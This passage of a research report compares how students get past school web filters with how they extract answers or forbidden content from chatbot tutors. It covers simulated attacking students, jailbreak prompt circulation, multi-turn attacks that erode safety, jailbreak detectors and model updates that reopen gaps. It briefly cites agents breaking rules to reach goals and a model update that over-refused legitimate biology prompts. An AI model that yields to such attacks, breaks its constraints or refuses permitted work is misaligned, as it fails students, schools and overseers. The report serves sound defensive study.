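In the dialogues where it succeeded, the trained student took an average of about six messages to get an answer out of Qwen-7B, and nearly eleven for Llama-8B and Qwen-32B. Real students may get bored or have a lesson to finish. The Turkish students had good reason to want answers, since the practice problems counted towards their grades, but those using GPT Tutor sent on average no more than about five messages per problem. Many of those messages were real attempts at the problem or requests for help. The average could hide a few very persistent students, but most evidently didn't behave like the trained student.

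The pilot in Washington state also suggests that the trained simulated student's results are closer to a worst case than to ordinary classroom use. Its rates of final answers were 7.7% with a teacher's rule against them and 16.2% without one, much closer to the untrained student's 4% to 14% than to the trained student's 34% to 82%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

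Real students can also switch to another chatbot, which neither simulated student could do. The Turkish researchers prevented this by supplying laptops to be used only for the tutor and having staff watch the room. Students at home aren't supervised this way, so they may give up on a strict tutor after one or two refusals. Leakage would then stay low because the students had left. A vendor could check its logs for conversations that end soon after a refusal, but it couldn't see where the student went next.

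## How many students try, and why

The leakage rates come from simulated students set on getting the answer. How much the rates matter in a school depends on how many real students try, how often, and what they want. Most of the evidence on web filters comes from surveys in which students describe their own behaviour, while most of the evidence on chatbots comes from logs of what students typed, which often don't show how many students typed it.

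### What students say about getting past filters

The best American figure comes from a national online survey that the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, ran from June to August 2024. CDT's *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports that 62% of high school students said they had used workarounds to avoid their school's filter during the 2023–24 school year, and 75% of teachers said their students had. The percentages cover the 1,248 students in grades 9 to 12 and the 977 teachers of grades 6 to 12 who said their school filtered the web, which was nearly everyone in the sample.

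The survey's slides, CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), break the answers down by frequency.

| Workarounds in the school year | Students, about themselves | Teachers, about their students |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more times | 18% | 29% |
| Three to five times | 20% | 28% |
| Once or twice | 24% | 18% |
| Never | 36% | 15% |
| Not sure | 2% | 10% |

The largest group of students never used a workaround, and the next largest used one once or twice in a year. The filter may have stopped those students many other times, so CDT goes too far in concluding that workarounds make filters ineffective.

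The 62% probably also includes many students who simply switched to another device or network. The question named no particular method, so a student who opened a blocked page on a phone with its own data connection could reasonably answer yes. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* describes Aleeza Siddique, a 15-year-old in northern California who avoids the filter without bypassing it. She uses her school Chromebook as little as possible and does her homework on her own laptop, away from the school's Wi-Fi. Other students may have kept quiet about things that could get them into trouble. Nobody knows the size of either error, so the safest reading is that most American high school students avoid the filter by some means at least once a year, and that a smaller, unknown share bypass it.

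### Why the teachers' figure isn't a share of students

News reports often use the teachers' 75% instead. The Markup, for example, took it to mean that filters aren't keeping students from the websites they want. But each teacher was answering for all of his or her students, so knowing of one case was enough to answer yes.

Suppose every teacher has 100 students and notices every workaround. If 1.4% of students used one, independently, about 75% of teachers would have at least one case to report. Real teachers miss most of what happens on students' screens, so the true share could also be far higher than 1.4%, and the teachers' figure is compatible with almost any share of students.

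The reported frequencies have the same problem. Teachers can report more frequent workarounds than students do without either group being wrong, though CDT presents the difference as a disagreement. If six students in a class each get past the filter once, the teacher can correctly answer "six or more times" and each student "once or twice".

The unsourced claim by Lightspeed Systems that one in three students has tried to bypass a filter can't settle the matter either.

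### How few use a VPN

British surveys cover one method, the VPN, in more detail. Childnet's *Young people's use of VPNs* (2025) reports a November 2025 survey of 2,018 children aged 8 to 17. The polling company Opinium ran it for Childnet, an online safety charity, and Nominet, which runs the UK's domain names. It found that 21% of the children had used a VPN. Of those 432 children, 16% had used one to get round their school's Wi-Fi blocks and monitoring, and 5% gave that as their main reason, which is about 3% and 1% of all the children surveyed. Only about 20 children gave it as their main reason, and Opinium treats any answer from fewer than 50 as only indicative.

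A survey for the UK government gives a similar result by a different method. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) found that 26% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN. Of those, 27% used it to reach particular websites, apps or games, and 40% of that group said their school or home network had blocked what they wanted. Multiplying these percentages gives about 3% of all children in that age range, some of whom were getting round their parents' blocks rather than their school's.

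The VPN Trust Initiative's *New YouGov research finds VPNs are not widely used by children* (2026) reports that 5% of 2,558 children had used a VPN for any kind of circumvention, including reaching sites blocked at school. The Initiative, an industry group that opposes restrictions on VPNs, paid for the survey. The survey's figure for overall VPN use also looks low. It found that 14% of children had used a VPN in the past 12 months, whereas BMG Research found 22% in the past three months, and the longer period should give the higher number.

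Children may have under-reported in BMG Research's survey too, because in most cases a parent answered first and then handed them the device. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre compared this to asking a driver to admit speeding with a policeman in the passenger seat. The true share is probably higher than 3%, but it would have to be about 20 times that to match CDT's 62%.

Some of that gap comes from differences in country, age and wording. Most of it probably comes from the fact that a VPN takes more effort than many other ways of getting round a school filter. Answers to BMG Research's questions about age checks show that children prefer easier methods when they have them. About 24% of all children had got past an age check by pretending to be someone else, most often with a false date of birth, while 10% had used a setting or tool that changed their apparent location.

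### What chatbot logs count

Half of US students said they used AI for school in 2024–25, according to MeriTalk SLG's account of a later CDT survey, so many now have the chance to test a guardrail. The largest record of what they do comes from Securly, the filter company. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that Securly analyzed nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI in more than 1,300 districts, from December 2025 to February 2026, and that about one in five was "problematic".

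Securly lets a district set rules for AI use, and the AI deflects requests that break them, for instance by offering general information on a topic instead of finishing the assignment. Of the deflected requests, 95% were from students trying to get their schoolwork done for them. Games made up 2%, sexual content a little under 1%, firearms or hunting about the same, and gambling, drugs and hate roughly 0.5% each.

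Securly also flagged about 2% of all interactions as possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. A student who asks a chatbot about suicide needs an adult's help, and counting that message as an attempt to get past a guardrail would be a mistake.

Securly's one in five is better evidence than Lightspeed's one in three, because it has a time period, a total and a list of categories. But it still isn't a share of students, since one student who asks for 40 answers adds as much to it as 40 students who ask once. The figure also depends on each district's rules, so the same request can be problematic in one district and acceptable in another. A deflected request isn't necessarily a bypass attempt, because a student who asks for the answer to question 4 may not know that this is against the rules. The count would also miss successfully disguised requests, since the AI wouldn't deflect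 them.

In *Tutor, Not Solver*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined 31 conversations with PeteChat, a chatbot tutor for a Python programming course at Purdue University. They classed 13.4% of students' messages as testing the system's boundaries and 7.0% as seeking a direct answer. On homework, the share testing boundaries was 22.0%.

Those percentages come from only 142 student messages. The 22.0% is 11 messages out of 50, and one or two persistent students could have written most of them. The category also includes probing what the system can do, which any curious new user might try. PeteChat had no homework guardrails yet, and it sometimes gave the solution. The log is evidence that students test a tutor's limits even when it has few, but it can't show how they react to a refusal.

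*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 309 students through a 15-week cybersecurity course at Arizona State University in spring 2025. The students sent 142,526 messages to a chatbot tutor instructed to guide them with questions. Two researchers developed categories from a sample of the messages, and a language model sorted the rest. Only 3.5% of the messages asked for the full solution.

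That amounts to 4,984 requests, or about 16 per student over the course. Some students may have asked far more often than others, and the requests were spread unevenly across conversations. In about half of the longer conversations, which the researchers call reactive, students kept pasting in code and errors for the tutor to sort out, and 25.8% of these conversations included a request for the solution. In the rest, students asked more focused questions, and 11.8% included such a request. Overall, students asked for the solution at least once in about 19% of the longer conversations and more than once in 6 or 7%, so most who asked didn't ask again in the same conversation.

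The students were adults who had agreed to let researchers read their messages, and the tutor didn't have the solutions, so they had less to gain by asking for them. A school class might well ask more often.

Safety logs from children's chatbot tutors don't show how many students try to get past the guardrails. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (2024) describes Rori, a maths tutor that students use through WhatsApp. A safety filter checks every student message, and Rori can redirect or end the conversation if a message looks risky. Rori also opens the conversation and ends each of its messages with a question, which leaves students less room to steer it elsewhere. A count of flagged messages from such a system would include rudeness, distress and mischief, and few of the messages would be attempts to defeat the filter.

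### A button that gave the answer

One experiment comes close to measuring how many students want the answer when getting it takes no skill. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave students in a large introductory programming course in Australasia a tutor that explained ideas but didn't write code. Once students had started a chat, they could press a "See Solution" button that switched off the guardrail and produced the code. The lecturer had told the class they were welcome to use the button.

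Of the 885 students who took part, 50% pressed the button on at least one of the three problems and 14% pressed it on all three. On a debugging task where the fault was a single wrong starting value in a loop, 17% pressed it, compared with 38% on a harder one.

Students were allowed to press the button, so the 50% measures demand for answers, not willingness to defy a teacher. Some of the students who pressed it would never try to trick a tutor. A few who didn't press it said that doing so would have felt like cheating, and such students are presumably even less likely to attempt a bypass.

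Two other features of the experiment probably raised the number of presses. The instructions for the first problem told students to ask the tutor to write the code, which it was bound to refuse, and the button was available when it did. The tutor also couldn't see the problem unless the student described it, which made its help worse. But the whole task was worth only 0.1% of the course grade, and students would have a stronger reason to press the button on homework that counts for more. The 50% figure is therefore a rough guide to demand in one course, and probably far fewer students would work to defeat a guardrail than would press a button.

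Students who used the button on all three problems averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 for everyone else. Students in the weakest quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the strongest quarter to use it every time. The study can't show whether relying on solutions held these students back or they needed more help to begin with. Either way, a strict tutor will refuse struggling students more often than others.

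### Which motives carry over

Play is probably the main reason students get past filters, though the surveys give only indirect evidence. In CDT's survey, 82% of students thought schools should block explicit material, but only 35% thought they should block social media, and 73% of teachers said their school blocked it. Students are more likely to work around a rule they don't accept. BMG Research surveyed children who had chosen a website or app because it had no age check, and 52% said they were looking for online games or gaming communities. Those children weren't necessarily at school, but filter companies' recent concern with pages of games suggests that students at school want much the same thing.

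Little of this applies to chatbots. Games made up 2% of the requests that Securly deflected, and a tutor that only produces text is a poor substitute for a game or for friends on social media. Students who want to play will keep trying to get past the web filter.

Blocked schoolwork is a more respectable motive, and it is common. In CDT's 2024 survey, 68% of students and 71% of teachers said the filter had blocked something students needed for an assignment. CDT's *Off Task* (2023) found a similar figure, with nearly three-quarters of students saying that filters made assignments hard to complete. Siddique's Spanish teacher once built a lesson around links to the broadcaster Telemundo, and the filter blocked every link.

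Because 68% and 62% add up to 130%, at least 30% of students must have both run into blocked schoolwork and used a workaround. This overlap doesn't establish that the blocking led them to use the workaround. For example, a student blocked from a news article may have used a proxy on another day to play a game.

Schoolwork becomes the main motive with chatbots, and a less respectable one than it was with web filters, because a tutor withholds answers on purpose and filters only block assignments by accident. In CDT's survey, 59% of students thought schools should block sites that help students cheat on tests, but a rule like that is harder to follow the night before an assignment is due.

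Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest that deadlines matter less than students think. Students gave time pressure as one of their reasons for pressing the button, along with being stuck, laziness and curiosity. But about half of them used it whether they started several days early or on the last day. Only 35% of those who began on the first day used it, but the difference between starting dates wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.55). Deadlines did affect when students asked for solutions. The weakest quarter of the class made 52% of its requests on the last day, compared with 8% for the strongest quarter, mainly because weaker students did more of their work then. A school should therefore expect students to ask its tutor for solutions most often the night before work is due, even if the deadline leads few students to cheat who otherwise wouldn't.

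Curiosity leads students to test chatbots, as it did with web filters. Some of Kapoor and colleagues' students pressed the button to see whether the solution was right or to compare it with their own. Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, told Klein she expects students to experiment with guardrails and try to get around them. Students probably experiment more with a chatbot than with a filter, because a chatbot gives a different reply to every attempt, while a filter shows the same blocked page. Their curiosity may fade as the novelty does, and most of the logs come from the first year or two of a product's use.

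Status among classmates is the hardest motive to judge. In BMG Research's survey, 16% of VPN users said they used one partly because their friends did, but that could mean imitation or convenience as easily as showing off. A student who finds a working proxy can share it with the whole class straight away. A funny or forbidden chatbot reply can impress classmates too, but the logs don't record whom the student showed it to.

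### The determined few and the casual many

Most high school students get around the filter at some point, but a minority accounts for most of the workarounds. Of every 100 students in CDT's survey, 18 were in the top group, which used workarounds at least six times each. If those 18 did so exactly six times each, while the middle group averaged four times and the bottom group one and a half, they would still account for nearly half of the total. If they did so 30 times each, which is less than once a week, they would account for more than four-fifths.

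A school that wants fewer bypasses should therefore concentrate on the heavy users, who are also the most likely to find another way when the school blocks one. Casual users probably rely on whatever method is easy at the time, and many would give up if it became harder.

Unlike getting past a web filter, asking a tutor for the answer needs no tool and almost no effort. Half of one university class pressed a permitted button. The cybersecurity students asked for solutions about 16 times each on average, but they rarely repeated the request in the same conversation. Casual students probably make most of these attempts, and for them the useful measure of a tutor is how it handles a plain request and one or two follow-ups.

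Attempts to get dangerous or sexual material are much rarer. If the deflected requests are the one in five interactions that Securly counted as problematic, requests for sexual content make up about 0.2% of all interactions. Most of these were presumably blunt, like those in the logs that the MinorBench researchers read, and students who disguise their requests must be fewer still. The low rate is little comfort, because a single success can do harm and the student who succeeds may be the most persistent in the school. A vendor can reasonably judge its answer guardrail by how it works on ordinary students, but it has to test its dangerous-content guardrails against the most determined attacker it can find.

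## How workarounds spread and how quickly they are closed

Most students who get around a filter only once or twice a year probably copy someone else's method. Whether they can find one that still works depends on how fast new workarounds reach them and how fast the school closes the old ones. Students have been finding new proxies, and schools have been blocking them, for more than twenty years. A chatbot's developer can close some gaps for every school at once, but a student who keeps trying may still get past a guardrail that nearly always works.

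### How students hear about a workaround

Haselton (2005), in *bypass blocking software with StupidCensorship.com*, told Peacefire's members about a new anonymiser and predicted that every major filter company would soon block it, since Peacefire was advertising the address. He still expected it to work on many filtered computers, because a high proportion of them rarely received new blocklists. Either the subscription for updates had run out or the administrators seldom installed them. He also invited readers to leave an email address to hear about the next site as soon as it opened.

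Peacefire's home page, *bypass web filters (websense, 8e6, smartfilter, lightspeed, etc.)*, claimed 2.2 million subscribers to the group's mailing list by August 2012, though it didn't estimate how many were students. Peacefire mailed them the address of a new bypass site every three or four days. Employees of the filter companies had also joined the list, and they added each site to their databases as soon as the message arrived. But in most places the local filter's copy of the blocklist took another three or four days to update, so students on the list could usually use each site at school until about the time Peacefire sent the next one.

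Videos now reach far more children than most mailing lists could. *Security Advice for Parents and Children About Content Filtering and Circumvention* examined 839 videos from 33 searches run on YouTube and TikTok in March 2023. It found relevant advice in 399, about half of them aimed at children. It rated 92% of the children's videos as actionable, meaning they gave explicit steps, and 77% as accurate. Videos for parents were less often actionable (71%) but more often accurate (91%). At least 15% of the children's videos must therefore have given explicit steps that were at least partly wrong. The median children's video had 50,442 views, about nine times as many as the median video for parents.

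These figures cover more than schools, because some of the searches were about parental controls and screen-time limits. View counts also don't measure how many bypasses worked. One video about using a VPN had 111,000 views, and one viewer commented only "blocked...". But a video that explains a method can stay useful after a school blocks a particular address or VPN, because students can use the same method with another.

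Filter companies can find public links too, so some sharing has moved to places that outsiders can't see. *Keeping students safe from proxy bypass tools*, from PSBA, the network that serves Welsh public bodies, reports that students often get proxies through private, invitation-only groups, frequently in shared Google Docs. Many schools can't block Google Docs because they need it for lessons. Lightspeed Systems describes discussion threads for particular schools or districts where students post working links faster than most filters update. Both accounts accompany advertising for filters, but they are plausible, since small private proxies were also the hardest to block in Circumventor's day.

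### How long schools take to block a proxy

A school can't block a new proxy until somebody notices it. In *Filtering OT*, a message to a mailing list for school IT staff, Roger (2007) suggested searching the filter's logs for words such as "proxy" and "tunnel". Occasionally he browsed the logs himself and added a dozen sites to the blocklist, although he believed there were thousands. With this routine, how quickly a proxy is blocked depends mainly on when the technician next has time to check the logs.

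The best-known figures on blocking times come from a survey of 250 school IT staff in the United States and Britain by Bloxx, a company that sold web filters. *Schools Still Swatting Anonymous Proxy Usage* (Schaffhauser, 2014) reported that about two-thirds identified and blocked new proxies within a few hours, while a third took a few days, a week or longer. This slightly overstates the delays, because the slower third includes schools that needed only a day. Among the 185 British respondents, who made up most of the sample, 68% took a few hours, 11% took a day, 15% took a few days and 6% took a week or more (Information Security Buzz), so about a fifth took longer than a day. For the whole survey, Tech & Learning's *study schools vulnerable to anonymous proxies* reports that 27% took a day or more.

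Even the corrected figures are probably too optimistic. IT staff can only report proxies they found, so the survey would miss a proxy that a few friends used undetected for a whole term. Staff also seldom know when a student first used a proxy, which is the point from which the time to block should be measured. Nearly a third of the school respondents told Bloxx that proxies were "not a problem", but some of them may not have checked carefully.

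*Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies* (Fifield and Tsai, 2016) directly measured how quickly national censors block proxies for Tor, a network that people use for anonymity and to get past censorship. Tor's browser comes with the addresses of several of these proxies, called bridges. Anyone can read the addresses in the browser's published code, so a censor doesn't have to search for them. For about five months from December 2015, the researchers tested every 20 minutes whether computers in China, Iran and the United States could reach newly added bridges.

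China's firewall blocked five batches of new Tor bridges 7, 2, 18, 11 and 36 days after their public release, an average of about 15 days. Every bridge in a batch became unreachable at the same time, always on a weekday during daylight hours. Fifield and Tsai suspect that a person collected the addresses at irregular intervals and that an automatic process later blocked them. The firewall never blocked four bridges that appeared only in Tor's Android app, and the researchers saw no bridges blocked in Iran.

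It would be odd if most schools were faster than the Chinese government, so the measured delays are a reason to be sceptical of the survey, in which nobody measured anything. Schools may still have been faster, since a school has far less traffic to examine and its filter company does much of the work. China's censors may also have cared little about Tor, which few people there used. The delays also show that a censor with plenty of money and skill can leave a published address open for weeks if nobody checks the place where it was published.

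### How many proxies work at any one time

The average number of workarounds open at once equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time it takes to block one. Suppose 2,000 new proxies appear every week and a school blocks each one after six hours. Six hours is 1/28 of a week, so about 71 proxies are open at any moment. If the school takes three days instead, about 857 are open. The formula is reliable over any long period in which neither the rate nor the blocking time changes much.

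The figure of 2,000 a week is an illustration, because Bloxx's estimates varied widely. Schaffhauser's article gives thousands of new proxies a week, while Information Security Buzz quotes the company's chief executive saying thousands a day. In iTnews' *IT managers remain concerned about anonymous proxies*, a different Bloxx chief executive put it at "many hundreds" a week. The table shows how much the choice of figure matters. Its first row assumes a single school whose students hear about only two new proxies a week.

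| New proxies | Live if blocked after 6 hours | Live if blocked after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a week | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 2,000 a week | 71 | 857 |
| 2,000 a day | 500 | 6,000 |

Slow schools also raise the mean time to block a proxy more than one would expect from the survey's headline. If "a few hours" in the British figures means 6 hours, "a few days" means three days and "a week or more" means one week, the mean is nearly 28 hours, although two-thirds of schools take 6. With 2,000 new proxies a week, the average school would have about 330 unblocked at any time, and the slowest fifth of schools would account for three-quarters of the total across all schools.

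Blocking proxies quickly matters a great deal if students at a school hear about only a few of them, which is probably the case. If students could easily find every proxy on the web, cutting the number from 857 to 71 would be pointless, because a student needs only one that works. In the table's first row, if the two proxies reach students at random times, a school that takes three days to block a proxy will have at least one working about 58% of the time, compared with about 7% for a school that takes 6 hours. At the faster school, a determined student will wait or search for another proxy, but a casual one who tries a link from a friend will usually find it blocked.

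Peacefire's schedule fits the same formula. It released a new address every three or four days, and each lasted three or four days, so about one was live at any time, on average. Fifield and Tsai point out that anyone who knows a censor takes *n* days to block new proxies can exploit the delay by releasing them every *n* − 1 days. The censor then has to notice the pattern and block proxies sooner.

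Proxy developers can also replace blocked addresses faster than any schedule. Securly reports that by the time a school blocks one of a proxy's interchangeable addresses, the next is already circulating, and that developers share working links every day. If that is right, new addresses don't arrive at a fixed rate, because blocking one brings out its replacement. If a school blocked addresses twice as fast, replacements would appear twice as fast, and just as many addresses would still work. Blocking would reduce that number only if the supply of addresses ran out or the filter could recognise the proxy behind them.

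### Repeated tries at a chatbot

A chatbot's replies vary, so a student who gets past its guardrail once may just have been lucky. If each try has a 3% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or about 46% for 20 tries. The chance is the same whether one student tries 20 times or 20 students try once each. If every student in a class of 30 tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%.

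So a guardrail that holds 97% of the time is weaker than it sounds. The best-defended maths tutors leaked the answer in about 3% of conversations with a simulated student trained to extract answers. But each try was a whole conversation, so 20 tries would take more work than most homework problems.

But the tries are rarely independent. Resending the same message may achieve very little, because a model tends to make the same decision about it each time. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 141 prompts about biology to successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 made different decisions in only 6 of about 700 matched trials. If the models had been about equally likely to answer or refuse many of these prompts, the two versions would have disagreed much more often by chance. In the extreme case, a 3% success rate could mean that 3% of wordings always work and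 the rest never do, so a student who sent one wording 20 times would still have only a 3% chance of success.

Within a single conversation, the formula can instead underestimate a student's chances. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated user to push models towards harmful replies over many turns. The share of safe replies fell as the conversations lengthened, dropping to 15% for Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. It kept falling even when the user's messages became less objectionable. The paper attributes this to the influence of a model's earlier replies on its later ones, which makes a model that has started to go along with a request more likely to continue. A student who got a little help on the third try would therefore have a better chance on the fourth than the formula predicts.

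Students can also raise their chances by changing their approach after a refusal, as EduZone's adaptive attackers did. Vendors can lower those chances by limiting the number of tries. Khanmigo automatically emails an adult when it flags a message, which probably stops many students from trying again. The 46% figure is a useful warning about small failure rates, but it isn't a forecast for any particular product.

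When a school blocks a proxy, everyone who relied on it loses access. But students who have prompted a chatbot tutor into revealing tonight's homework answers still have them after the vendor blocks that prompt. They can also send the answers to classmates, which is easier than explaining the prompt, so one success may be enough when the whole class has the same homework.

General-purpose prompts, which claim to unlock a chatbot for any request, do spread much like proxies. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that they reached websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord, so they evidently stayed in circulation for weeks or months in 2023. Some of the people sharing them on Discord asked others not to post them publicly, for fear that developers would notice. A proxy shared in a private Google Doc likewise reaches fewer users but lasts longer.

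### Fixing a gap for every school at once

Filter companies serve many schools, and one of them, Lightspeed, says that detecting a proxy site in one district helps it protect the others. But the company still has to add each site to its list. A chatbot's developer can instead change the model itself. The change then reaches every school product that uses the model, and it applies to requests that nobody has made yet.

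Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a central change can do. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, such as committing violence. Google released versions of the model in March, May and June 2025, replacing it twice during the study and withdrawing the older versions. In some of the worst categories, the June version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. The researchers credit their own work with part of the improvement, though results had fluctuated between versions. The new releases were also six weeks apart, whereas most schools claimed to block a proxy within a few hours.

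A separate checker can be updated faster than the model it protects. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a checker to recognise general-purpose bypass prompts. They collected 3,900 bypass attempts and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023 and trained the checker on the first month. Left unchanged, it missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. So most bypass prompts at the end of the year still resembled the early ones, but the checker was slowly becoming obsolete.

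Piet and colleagues then retrained the checker every week on its own verdicts, without new labels from people. This cut the share of attacks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand. Self-training works only if attacks change gradually, because a checker that misses a completely new kind of attack will label it harmless and then be trained on that mistake. For those cases the researchers built a second detector, which takes the suspicious part of a prompt, attaches it to questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. It missed more attacks overall but caught some new kinds that the first checker didn't.

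A school vendor could do something similar but shouldn't expect results as good as these. The study covered single messages meant to work for any forbidden request, and it assumed the senders weren't trying to evade the checker. A trojanised prompt is usually written for one specific request, may take several turns, and comes from a student who can see when it has failed and reword it.

### Updates that reopen gaps

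A school that blocks a proxy address normally keeps it blocked, but a chatbot's new model may answer requests that the old one refused. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and then to their successors. Attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 than against Claude Sonnet 3.5, although the Claude models remained the safest of the four families. Mistral's and Alibaba's models improved slightly.

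The size of the decline is unclear because the paper's numbers conflict. It reports that text-only attacks on OpenAI's models became 4% less successful, but its own success rates increase from about 4% to 26%. Different people also rated the replies from each generation of models. The paper's figures consistently show that the overall attack success rate rose for both companies. Both newer models refused far fewer requests outright, which may explain much of the change, since a model that answers more requests has more chances to answer badly.

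*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found similarly mixed results. It tested whether models working on their own would break rules to reach a goal. That is a different problem from resisting a student, but the paper compared old and new models on the same 40 scenarios. Violations fell in five of nine product families and rose in four, including rises of nearly 23 percentage points in the Grok family and 15 in the GPT family. KORA's child-safety scores, which are closer to the school setting, are just as uneven.

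An update can also make a model too strict. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 of the 141 biology prompts that version 4.6 had answered, and it didn't answer any that 4.6 had refused. The researchers concluded that the change had blocked more legitimate research without catching more harmful requests. A mistake in a model affects every school that uses it, on every topic it now handles differently, whereas a mistaken blocklist entry blocks only one website. A vendor should therefore keep the prompts that once got past its product's guardrails and run them again, along with some ordinary schoolwork, whenever the underlying model changes.

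### Which workarounds should last

Students will probably keep finding new proxies, and schools will keep blocking them, for as long as filters rely mainly on addresses. New addresses cost almost nothing, students can share them within minutes, and a school can only block an address after it appears. Filters that detect a proxy by its code or behaviour should slow this cycle but probably won't end it.

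General-purpose prompts for getting past chatbots' guardrails should become less useful to students. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, but over seven hours for another model released six months later. They used a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to invent a new attack for the second, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. A student who copies an old prompt from a discussion thread is unlikely to get past the safeguards of a model like the second.

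That protection is far from universal, and the institute still found a way past every system it tested. On one model, its experts needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of forbidden request. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested four leading models in July 2026 for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some school products also run on open models, which anyone can download. The developers of these models can't repair copies already in use, so each vendor has to repair its own.

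The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The effort the company had put into its defences mattered most. Companies have good reason to focus that effort on blocking requests about weapons and cyberattacks, so requests for finished homework will probably get less of it. The cycle of workarounds and fixes could still nearly end for tutors that have the answer and check their replies against it. For essays, and for any homework the vendor hasn't seen in advance, students will probably still be finding wordings that work by themselves years from now.

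## Wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed material

Stricter rules let a school stop more workarounds, but they also stop more honest work. Any filter or guardrail can over-block, which stops legitimate material, or under-block, which lets through material the rule was meant to stop. A checker typically scores each request on how suspicious it looks and blocks everything above a cut-off. Some honest requests look suspicious and some forbidden ones look innocent, so a lower cut-off blocks more of both kinds. Switching on another category in a web filter that relies on category lists has the same effect.

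A checker that better separates material that should be blocked from material that should be allowed can reduce both errors at once. But most schools can only change their checker's settings or buy a different one.

### Health sites at three settings

The Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health policy organisation now called KFF, measured this trade-off in 2002. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues imitated a teenager by running 24 searches on health topics and 6 for pornography. They sorted the 3,987 results into 2,467 health pages, 516 pornographic pages and 1,004 others. They tested seven filters, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three levels of strictness. The table shows the averages.

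| Setting | Health pages blocked | Pornographic pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

In the sample, moving from the least restrictive setting to the intermediate one blocks about 15 more pornographic pages and about 90 more health pages. Moving to the strictest setting blocks about 5 more pornographic pages and nearly 470 more health pages. These counts are rough because they are calculated from rounded percentages, but blocking a few more pornographic pages clearly doesn't justify blocking so many more health pages.

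Even at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health pages found with certain search terms, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", so some students faced more blocking than the 1.4% suggests. InternetNews' *Study* reports that a survey of 20 school districts and library systems found only one using that setting. Richardson predicted that some filters would block pages describing the study (PBS, 2002).

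### State curricula and district records

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Online Policy Group ran a much larger test of filters on ordinary schoolwork. EFF (2003) searched Google for every topic in the state curricula of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina and kept up to 50 results for each. This produced 973,215 pages, counting repeats. The researchers checked the pages against two filters widely used in schools, N2H2's Bess and SurfControl.

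Bess, tested at one high school's settings, blocked 3.24% of the pages. SurfControl blocked 0.28% with the categories that most schools used, 0.36% with three more switched on, and 69.79% with every category switched on, which EFF thought few schools would do. As in the Kaiser test, the results depended heavily on the settings.

EFF claims that 97% to 99% of the blocked pages were blocked wrongly. Bess blocked 294 pages that the researchers could open, and only 3 of them contained pictures that CIPA required schools to block. For SurfControl it was 9 of 324. SurfControl could therefore let through more than 99% of curriculum pages even though nearly all the pages it blocked were ones that CIPA did not require schools to block.

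The figure is high partly because EFF counted every block that CIPA didn't require as an error, including blocks a school had chosen to place on gambling and chat sites. The error rate could be much lower if judged by the filter companies' own categories. For the topic of dating, for example, EFF found that only 4 of 63 blocked pages didn't belong in any blocked category. The figure is also high because searches for curriculum topics turn up very little pornography, so even a fairly accurate filter would produce mostly false alarms.

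Some of the errors were silly. SurfControl classed a guide to punctuation as sexually explicit, and EFF wondered whether the word "period" was the cause. More seriously, Bess blocked 12% of the results for a North Carolina topic on recognising depression and seeking help for it.

The filters also let some pornography through. EFF searched the unblocked pages for sexual words and examined any page with at least three of them. It found 11 cases that CIPA would probably have required the filters to block, 3 missed by Bess and 8 by SurfControl. SurfControl blocked less overall, so it would be expected to miss more, but the numbers are too small to prove much. The search would have missed pages with pictures and little text.

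EFF opposed mandatory filtering and intended the study as evidence for lawsuits. The study's arithmetic is also sometimes careless. For example, EFF reports that SurfControl wrongly categorised 78% of a sample of supposedly sexual pages, but gives the count as 87 of 93, which is 94%. The overall blocking rates are more reliable because they need only a count of blocked pages.

Two decades later, The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) examined what districts' filters had blocked. The reporters asked 26 districts for records, and 16 provided them. Their filters had logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. In the 13 districts that gave categories, games and social media were among the most frequently blocked. Pornography and nudity weren't in any of those districts' top ten.

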